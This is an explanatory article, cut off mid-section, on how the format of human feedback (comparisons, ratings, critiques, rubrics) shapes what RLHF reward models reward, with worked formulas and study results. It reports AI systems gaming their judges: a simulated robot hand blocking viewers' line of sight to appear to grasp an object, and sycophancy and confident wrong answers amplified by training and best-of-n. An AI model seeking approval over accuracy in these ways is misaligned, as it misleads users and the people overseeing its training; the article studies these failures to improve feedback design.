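# How the format of human feedback shapes what AI systems learn to optimize

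## What is human feedback, and what is meant by its format?

Human feedback consists of people's judgments of an AI model's outputs, which developers then use to train the model. The feedback format is the form in which a judgment is requested and recorded, such as a choice between two answers, a score or a written comment. The best-known use of these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score highly on a reward learned from them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the companies using RLHF on their chatbots. People still provide such judgments; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a model released in September 2026, mentions crowd workers whose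 tasks include "preference selection".

### From predicting text to pleasing a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers for people to compare.

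The probabilities come first from pre-training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it hasn't been specifically trained to be helpful. That training comes in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the answer and assign the reward. Most advice, explanations and summaries can't be checked this way, so someone has to judge them.

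Casper and colleagues describe RLHF as having three steps. First, developers collect answers from the model and ask people to judge them. Second, they use the judgments to train a reward model, which predicts from a prompt and an answer how well people would like that answer, using a formula that depends on the feedback format. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because without one, language models have often learned to produce high-scoring nonsense. Developers can then repeat the three steps with new judgments.

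Training needs many more scores than people have time to give, so the reward model supplies them. People never see most of the answers it rewards. A judge's habits, good or bad, spread through the reward model to prompts the judge never saw.

The usual reason for asking people to judge answers instead of writing better ones is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, calls this a core intuition of the method. It is plausible for a poem about a goldfish, but less obviously true of a legal argument, or of any answer whose faults take specialist knowledge to find.

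### One opinion in four formats

Suppose someone asks a model why the Earth has seasons, and the model gives two answers. The plain answer reads: "The Earth's axis is tilted. Each half of the planet leans towards the Sun for part of the year, and then it gets longer days and more direct sunlight." The polished answer reads: "Great question! The seasons come from the Earth's elliptical orbit. At perihelion, our closest approach to the Sun, the planet receives more solar energy and we enjoy summer. At aphelion, the farthest point, winter sets in."

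The polished answer is wrong, because the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter. But the answer uses technical terms correctly and sounds like a teacher wrote it.

Suppose a judge remembers little astronomy from school. The judge somewhat prefers the polished answer but has one doubt, because if distance from the sun caused summer, the whole planet should have summer at once. Each format would record this opinion as follows.

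| Format | The judge's reply |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison: which answer is better? | The polished one. |
| Rating of each answer from 1 to 7 | Plain answer 5, polished answer 6. |
| Critique: what is right or wrong with the polished answer? | "Clear and detailed. But if distance causes summer, why is it summer in Australia in December?" |
| Rubric: a fixed list of criteria | Correct cause: plain yes, polished unsure. Easy to follow: yes for both. Enough detail: plain no, polished yes. |

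The comparison records the preference but not the doubt. The two ratings show that the preference was slight, but they also leave out the doubt. Only the critique gives the reason for suspicion, and someone must interpret that sentence before feeding it into a reward model. The rubric records uncertainty about the cause, but whoever adds up the rubric must still decide how to weigh an "unsure" there against a "no" for detail.

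The illustration holds the judge's opinion fixed across formats, but real people may well form a different opinion when they have to write down reasons than when they only have to click.

A comparison also doesn't record whether the winning answer is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. If the model had given two false explanations of the seasons, one would still have won.

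### What makes up a format

*Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback in text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, treats feedback as a function h that takes an input x and one or more outputs y₁, …, yₙ and returns a piece of feedback f from a set F of possible replies. For a thumbs up or down, n is 1 and F has two members. For a ranking, n is at least 2 and F contains every possible order. For a critique, F contains almost anything a person could write. Much of the difference between formats comes from n and F, though the conditions under which the judge works also matter.

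Feedback formats differ in how many answers a judge sees at once. A judge who sees a single answer has to rate it against a standard they keep in mind, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider very hard to do consistently. With a second answer, the judge can compare the two. Longer rankings yield more information per judgment but are more tiring to produce.

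A comparison records which output the judge preferred, but not by how much. In an invented example from Casper and colleagues, a judge always values a modest kind of output at 1. An ambitious kind is worth 10, but the judge recognises its merit only 40% of the time and values it at 0 otherwise. With the same judge, the modest kind wins 60% of comparisons, but the ambitious kind has the higher average rating, by 4 to 1.

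A comparison can also force a choice or allow a tie. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used eight points, an even number, so there was no middle option. Some researchers add an "incomparable" button and discard those cases; others treat a tie as a 50% chance for each answer. Training can use much less than judges express. Anthropic, for example, reduced its eight levels to a plain A-or-B before training the reward model. Written reasons can also go unused. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to act as judges, points out that the dominant method rewards only a correct final verdict and ignores any explanation given with it.

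Feedback formats also differ in whether the judge gives one overall verdict or assesses separate criteria. Fernandes and colleagues give the example of a Portuguese sentence that praises Portuguese food as the best in the world, which a machine translates as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". Their example of an overall score is 0.7, which is fairly high for a translation that reverses the original meaning. A scheme used by professional translators would instead mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. Rubrics similarly use separate criteria in AI training, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

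The timing of feedback also matters. A user can press thumbs up right after reading an answer, or report a week later whether the advice worked. Immediate feedback is much easier to collect, but users give it before they have seen the consequences of the advice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) worry about a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time.

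Lastly, the judge may have help from a search engine, an AI assistant that points out flaws, or two models arguing opposite sides. This help can lead to over-reliance, where the judge accepts the assistant's verdict when it is wrong.

These choices can be combined freely, so "comparison versus rating" is a crude way to distinguish formats. One comparison format might give people a tie button, a rubric and a fact-checking assistant, while another asks only for a quick click on the nicer of two paragraphs. Kaufmann and colleagues do not name a best type of feedback, saying that it may depend on the task, the user and the system being trained.

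### Reliability and validity

Two standards from psychology and survey research help in comparing formats. Reliability is how closely judgments agree, between judges or for the same judge over time. Validity is how well judgments measure what they are meant to measure, such as accuracy.

Human judges disagree with each other and with themselves. Casper and colleagues collect agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three early RLHF projects, some between judges and some between judges and researchers. Choosing at random between two options would give 50%. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the greeting "Hello" three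 times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues suspect that this person had no real opinion of the greeting and gave scores because the form required them. They did not train a model on the data, so their figures don't show how such inconsistency affects a trained system.

A judgment can also be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues use the example of rating how "helpful" an answer is. A judge who reads "helpful" as "informative" may give the same scores month after month, even though the developer wanted to know whether the answer was emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal the mismatch, because the judge is consistent. In the seasons example, a hundred judges who all learned the distance story could agree almost unanimously on the polished answer.

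The usual remedy for unreliable judgments is to average many of them, which reduces random errors but not errors the judges share. Inconsistent judges may also tend to err in the same direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent judges gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent judges changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. Consistency alone cannot establish whether the stricter verdicts were also more accurate.

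### Approval is the target

Training raises the reward model's score, which is a prediction of human approval, so the language model learns to give whatever answers judges approve of. This makes it more accurate when judges approve of accurate answers. The main difficulty is that, in experiments, people sometimes approve of convincing answers that are wrong.

Casper and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, because from that angle they could not tell this apart from reaching for it. This happened even though no one was careless, because the images lacked the information the viewers needed to judge the hand's behavior.

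The equivalent in text is a distractor, a feature such as length or a confident tone that is irrelevant to the stated criterion but can sway the judge. Distractors need not start out as deception. Casper and colleagues argue that if the base model's confident answers happen to be right more often, the reward model can learn that confidence itself is good, and training will then produce more of it whether or not the facts support it. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, can grow in a similar way. Lambert notes that it reflects issues in people that developers usually don't think to cover in the criteria they give judges.

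The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses the heading "systematic human error" for research on how human judgments can push training in a wrong direction. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda for UK AISI's international fund *The Alignment Project*, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning, moral blind spots and peculiar prior beliefs as reasons this can happen. It assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in principle know, even if it is not immediately apparent. It also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its judges and any AI assistants that help them. A typical case is a person who has to approve code without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run.

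AISI calls this a problem of mechanism design, the economists' term for choosing the rules of a procedure so that it gives good results with the participants available. On this view, asking judges to try harder is not enough. AISI asks whether confident judges should count for more, whether judges should discuss a case before rating it, and whether giving them more time to reflect is worth getting fewer judgments. None of these changes is certain to help. For example, giving confident judges more weight improves results only if they are right more often, and a fluent wrong answer may make judges very confident.

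Much depends on the assumption that an answer has a true quality that can be known. This assumption fits the question about the seasons, where one answer is false whatever anyone thinks of it. It fits less well in the case of the PRISM judge who scored a neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues would say that this person may have had no settled preference to get right or wrong.

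### When the judge is itself a model

Much of the feedback in training no longer comes from people. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that AI judges, models that evaluate other models' outputs, are used in place of human judgment to train, grade and refine leading systems. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data, and that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) states that AI judges are usually trained on single scores and pairwise comparisons, which are also formats for human feedback.

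AI judges are also convenient for research because they work quickly and without tiring, but the results may not apply to people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with human preferences about as well as people agree with one another, but adds that even the best judges deviate from human judgment in systematic ways. Both can be true because a judge can agree with people well on average and still make large errors on one kind of answer.

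Hedging is such a case. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models as judges, measuring their verdicts without training any model. In one task, the models saw a question and a reference answer, then marked another answer as correct or incorrect. Some of these answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure", which did not change whether they were correct. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were worded neutrally and 47.8% when they expressed uncertainty. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell from 94.8% to 91.8%. The study's human judges went by whether the answer was correct, so the small model's verdicts were a poor guide to how these people treated hedged answers.

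## How do comparisons and ratings become a reward?

A reward model has to give each answer a number, but judges rarely supply numbers that training can use directly. They choose one of two answers, or pick a point on a scale that the next judge may read differently. Developers therefore use a loss function, a formula for how badly the reward model's scores fit the judgments, and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Comparisons and ratings need different loss functions, so the same judges with the same opinions can produce a reward model that scores one answer higher if they compare the answers and the other higher if they rate them.

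### From choices to scores

Comparisons usually go through the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, p. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

P(A beats B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

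An answer three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three comparisons out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the next step is to write each strength as p = exp(r), which is positive whatever r is. The number r is the reward. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) leaves only the difference between the two rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

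The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes another reading of the same formula. Each answer has one true reward, which a judge perceives with some random error, and the judge picks whichever answer seems better. Disagreement between judges is then a result of errors about a shared truth. Real judges may instead disagree because they want or know different things, which the formula does not account for.

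Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Multiplying thousands of probabilities is clumsy, so developers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that a better fit means a smaller number. Each comparison then contributes

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is higher by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down, and the push is stronger when the reward model had assigned a low probability to the judge's choice.

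Suppose many judges compare the same pair and a share q of them choose A. The average loss is smallest when the predicted probability of choosing A equals q, which means that r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)). This difference in reward depends on the share of judges who choose A, not on how strongly they prefer it. Even q is hard to learn from real datasets, because they typically contain only one comparison for each pair and the reward model has to estimate q from similar pairs (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*).

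### From ratings to scores

Ratings need less machinery. If a judge gives an answer the score s, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (r(answer) − s)²

If several judges rate the same answer, the average loss is smallest when r equals the mean of their ratings. For example, if three judges give ratings of 2, 6 and 7, the target is 5, even though none of them gave that rating.

A reward model trained on ratings keeps the units of the rating scale. A Bradley–Terry reward has no fixed zero, because adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an NVIDIA study. The model trained on ratings typically gave scores between 0 and 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654 on a set of test answers. A developer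 could use the first model to discard every answer that scores below 3, but the second model's scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt.

### What the formulas leave out

Whitfill and Slocum describe two hypothetical comparisons in which nearly 100% of judges would agree on the winner. In one, the losing answer is identical to the winner except for an obvious spelling error. In the other, the losing answer contains dangerous medical advice. Because the vote is nearly unanimous in both, the Bradley–Terry formula assigns the same value to fixing the spelling error as to removing the dangerous advice.

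Like Anthropic, other developers have discarded the strength of their judges' preferences before training. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) reports that several major open RLHF projects collected graded preferences, then reduced them to two or three values. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps ratings separately.

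Small changes to the loss can make it account for the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues had judges label each preference as slight (m = 1), ordinary (m = 2) or strong (m = 3), and tried two ways of using m. A margin loss, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), requires a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. A scaled loss, −m · ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one, without requiring any particular gap.

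Another option is to replace the win or loss with a value in between. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) gives each label a number from 0 to 1. If "slightly better" counts as 0.7, training targets a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, instead of pushing the two rewards as far apart as possible. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories, to match the gap between rewards to the strength of preference that judges expressed.

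Ties cause a related problem, because the standard Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) proves that ignoring ties can bias the estimated strength of preferences, even with unlimited data, and adds ties to the model as a third outcome. Language models trained with this version did better than those trained with the standard one, though AI judges had supplied the preferences.

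Ratings record how strongly a judge favors an answer, but each judge decides what the numbers mean. If one judge starts at 7 and subtracts a point for each fault, while another reserves 7 for the best answer of the month, a mediocre answer rated by the first can score higher than an excellent answer rated by the second. These differences average out when enough judges rate each answer, but with only one or two, an answer's reward depends partly on who rated it.

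A thumbs up or down is a rating with only two values. A simple loss uses σ(r) as the probability of a thumbs up, so the loss is −ln σ(r) for a thumbs up and −ln(1 − σ(r)) for a thumbs down. Lambert also names Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly. It makes answers with a thumbs up more likely than in the original model, and answers with a thumbs down less likely.

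### The same judges, two different winners

Let A be the plain, correct explanation of the seasons from the earlier example, and B the polished, wrong one. Suppose 40% of judges check the fact and choose A, while the other 60% don't check and choose B. B then wins 60% of the comparisons, which gives it a reward lead of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405.

Now the judges rate both answers from 1 to 7 instead. The table shows three sets of ratings that all fit the same choices.

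| Case | Checkers (40%) | Other judges (60%) | Mean ratings | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others mildly prefer B | A 6, B 2 | A 5, B 6 | A 5.4, B 4.4 | A |
| Others strongly prefer B | A 6, B 2 | A 3, B 7 | A 4.2, B 5.0 | B |
| Checkers use a narrow range | A 5, B 4 | A 5, B 6 | A 5.0, B 5.2 | B |

In the first case, ratings favor the correct answer, A, because the judges who checked the fact object to B much more strongly than the others like it. With those ratings, A would win if more than 20% of judges checked the fact, whereas comparisons would require more than 50%. In the second case, B's polish impresses the other judges so much that ratings have no advantage over comparisons. The third case changes only how the checkers use the scale. They still prefer A but rate it only one point higher than B, so the majority's preference wins again.

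So ratings protect accuracy only when the better-informed judges also give more extreme scores. That is plausible for a dangerous error in medical advice, but less so for an ordinary factual slip, for which a well-informed judge who admires the prose may deduct only a point. Like the earlier illustration, this one assumes that judges' opinions stay the same across formats, although real judges' ratings often disagree with their own choices.

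### How optimization enlarges a small lead

A reward lead of 0.405 looks harmless, since it describes a group of judges who are close to evenly split. What matters is how hard the next stage of training pushes on it. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and training maximizes the average reward minus this penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the solution to this problem, written here with β for the weight of the penalty:

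π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after ideal training. For two answers, training multiplies the odds of B against A by exp((r(B) − r(A))/β). If β = 1, the invented lead turns even odds into 1.5 to 1, so the model gives the polished answer 60% of the time, as often as judges chose it. If β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4.05), or about 1.5¹⁰. Even odds become about 58 to 1, and the model gives the correct answer less than 2% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without any penalty, the model would give only the answer the majority prefers.

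The same β has a different effect on ratings. In the first case of the table, A leads by a full point, which β = 0.1 would turn into odds of about 22,000 to 1. A point on a seven-point scale and a unit of log-odds are different quantities, so these odds don't mean that ratings are far safer than comparisons, and a developer who switches formats has to choose β again.

A biased reward also has less effect on facts that the original model rarely gets wrong. The factor of 58 would raise the probability of a false answer from 1% to about 37%, but from 0.01% to only about 0.6%.

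Best-of-n amplifies differently because it uses only the order of the rewards. If the model is equally likely to write A or B and the reward model scores B higher, best-of-6 returns A only when all six samples are A. The chance of that is 1 in 64, whether B's reward is higher by 0.001 or by 5.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested the amplification of sycophancy on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers and requires no further training. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where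 agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as their theory predicted. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. They did not vary the feedback format, so we can't tell from this experiment whether reward models trained on ratings would have favoured agreement less often.

### Hidden differences between judges

In the seasons example, the reward model gets no information about who checked the fact. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model. Their examples include a judge's income, the day of the week and the judge's instructions. They prove that when hidden context varies, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from voting. An answer's Borda count is the share of judges who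 prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the learned rewards rank answers by their average actual win rate against the alternatives. Once training has minimized the loss, changing any single reward can't reduce it further. For each answer, this is true exactly when its average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual win rate.

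With two answers, the Borda count ranks the majority's choice first, but with three or more it may not. Suppose the model also writes answer C, which is true but vague: "The seasons come from the way the Earth travels around the Sun." The checkers rank the answers A, C, B, and the other judges rank them B, A, C. 60% of judges still prefer B to A, but all of them prefer A to C. A's average win rate is therefore 70%, against 60% for B, so A, the correct answer, earns the highest reward. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency as favouring broad acceptability over intense support, with the familiar complaint that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

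A's lead is fragile because it depends on how developers process the votes and which answers the model happens to write. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which would put B back on top in this example because it wins both of its contests. If the model had produced four rewordings of the polished answer instead of one, and judges split evenly between the rewordings, A's average win rate would fall to 52% and each polished version would have 54%. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that standard Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-copies in this way. Their remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to define which answers count as close.

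These results assume that the reward model can give any score to any answer, but a real one has to score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report that in a simplified version of such a model, training can give the lower reward to an answer that every judge prefers, because fitting other comparisons better outweighs fitting the unanimous one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that squared-error training on true utilities (how much each answer is worth to each person) converges to the average utility, whereas training on comparisons can favour a different answer. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on comparisons makes the chatbot leave it out. Averaging utilities would keep it in,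 because the information is very valuable to the few who need it and only a minor inconvenience to the others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons usually recover the order of average utilities if hidden differences shift the value of every answer in the same random way. The seasons example breaks this condition, since checking the fact lowers a judge's opinion of B but not of A. When the condition fails, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it has.

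The study looked for hidden context in real data using a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. It trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The reward model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of the pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. A version of the combined model that predicted a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged the answer by the low end, preferred the harmful answer in 13.4%. Its accuracy at recognising helpful answers was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the original combined model. The study did not train a chatbot with any of these reward models.

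### How much satisfaction can comparisons lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss in average utility using distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any model could achieve to the average utility of the model that training produces. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 4 means that users may get only a quarter of the best achievable average utility.

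In one analysis, each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry rule, choosing one answer over another with probability σ(k × difference in value). When k is large, users nearly always choose the answer they value more. Distortion is the best possible average value divided by the average value achieved. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below roughly k/2. For k = 5 the exact limit is 2.53, so users may get as little as 39% of the best possible average, even with unlimited data.

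The proof uses an example in which a small minority value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The majority slightly like every answer except the special one, which they value at 0. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so the data can't distinguish the special answer from the others. Yet it has by far the highest average value, because the minority like it much more than the majority like the other answers.

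RLHF can do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about k for decisive users and at most on the order of k². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with k. This happens when judges mostly compare answers that the language model hardly ever writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but scores other answers inaccurately, and training then uses these inaccurate scores to select among the other answers.

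Gölz and colleagues prove that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, always reaches the best possible guarantee. It trains a model whose answers win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against any rival model that stays equally close to the original. It does not reduce preferences to one score per answer.

These are all worst-case results in a mathematical model, so they give little indication of how large the loss is in practice. They also measure satisfaction, which may be unrelated to accuracy. If most users enjoy a false explanation more than the rest resent it, it has the higher average utility, and a method with perfect distortion would produce it.

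### Should judges say how much better an answer is?

Economists distinguish ordinal preferences, which only rank options, from cardinal ones, which also give the size of the differences between them. Whitfill and Slocum argue that training needs cardinal feedback even when there is only one person to please. In their proof, one model does better on the first of two prompts and another does better on the second. One developer might care more about the first prompt, and another might care more about the second. Both would make the same comparisons, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons has to select the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

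Whitfill and Slocum asked judges how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. They reason that $5 is worth five times as much as $1, but an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as one rated 1. The reward r is trained with the loss (r(better) − r(worse) − w)², where w is the stated amount. Five judges gave more than 25,000 amounts, without spending real money, and reported that each judgment took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

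In the first experiment, the models differed on only three prompts, so judges could say directly which of two models they preferred. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts was right 91.7% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum then trained two versions of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the human data, one with choices and one with amounts. For choices they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the language model without a separate reward model. For amounts they used a modified version of DPO. On new pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the answer that judges preferred 51.6% of the time, and the model trained on choices did so 51.1% of the time. An AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted the pairs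 by whether the better answer was better in substance or only in style. The model trained on amounts matched the judges slightly more often on the substance pairs (47.2% against 44.8%) and clearly less often on the style pairs (55.6% against 66.7%).

That pattern is consistent with strength labels shifting training from polish towards content, but the gain on substance is small, and both models did worse than chance there. The experiment also did not measure whether the trained models' answers were true.

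The standard objection to cardinal feedback is that scores are not comparable between people. One judge's "6" or "$5" has no common unit with another's, and $5 means less to a rich judge than to a poor one. Whitfill and Slocum mostly avoid the problem by treating the goal as the developer's own preference instead of a compromise between people. To combine the judges' ratings, they divided each judge's amounts by that judge's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the amounts vary. This stops a judge who writes large numbers from dominating, but it also assumes that everyone's feelings vary equally. In the seasons example, if the judges had rated only those two answers, dividing by the standard deviation would give every judge the same size gap between A and B, so the ratings would carry no more information than a 60–40 vote.

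*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends adding up people's utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both follow certain axioms of rational choice, and society treats people alike and is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every individual is, then the value of an outcome to society must be the sum of its values to individuals. The theorem gives a reason to add utilities but no way to measure them in a common unit. Lambert doubts that the axioms hold for feedback, because judges' preferences shift as they work, change with the wording of the question and are sometimes circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

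It may be possible to learn more than single comparisons reveal without asking judges for numerical ratings. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each judge reveal far more than one comparison from twice as many judges, because they show which preferences go together in the same person. The time a judge takes to choose can also indicate how strong a preference is.

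### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons, so a difference between two reward models could come from the prompts or the judges instead of the format. Wang and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by collecting both from the same people. Each judge saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, and then said which answer was better and by how much. Judges could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Most tasks had three to five judges.

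Comparisons and ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, judges still consistently preferred one answer. Comparisons picked up differences too small to show on a five-point scale.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Each model's score is how often it rated the better answer higher, averaged over four categories.

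| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled loss | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the judges recorded. Comparisons worked nearly as well as ratings once the scaled loss accounted for the strength of each preference, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. A further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1.

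The study offers less evidence about disputed cases like the seasons example, because Wang and colleagues discarded tasks on which judges differed widely, about 10% of the total, and left out the 22% of samples whose average preference rounded to zero. Excluding these is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it removes many of the pairs on which a well-informed minority might have objected to a popular answer. The judges also rated both answers before comparing them, which may have made them choose more carefully than they would have with a quick click.

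The study also trained language models, but not in a way that tests ratings against comparisons. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward model gave the best result, raising a model's score on Arena Hard, a test with an AI judge, from 55.7 to 85.0. Three models trained directly on the comparisons, one each with the regular, margin and scaled losses, scored between 52.6 and 52.9, so the scaled loss's advantage on RewardBench did not carry over to this test. A successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), collects human preferences across more tasks and languages.

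## Why do people judge the same answers differently in different formats?

In the worked examples so far, each judge had a fixed opinion, and only the way of recording it changed. But since the early 1970s, psychologists have found that people often form their preferences while answering a question. Different questions draw their attention to different features, so the same person can rank the same two options in opposite orders depending on which question they are asked.

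### Choosing a gamble and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for.

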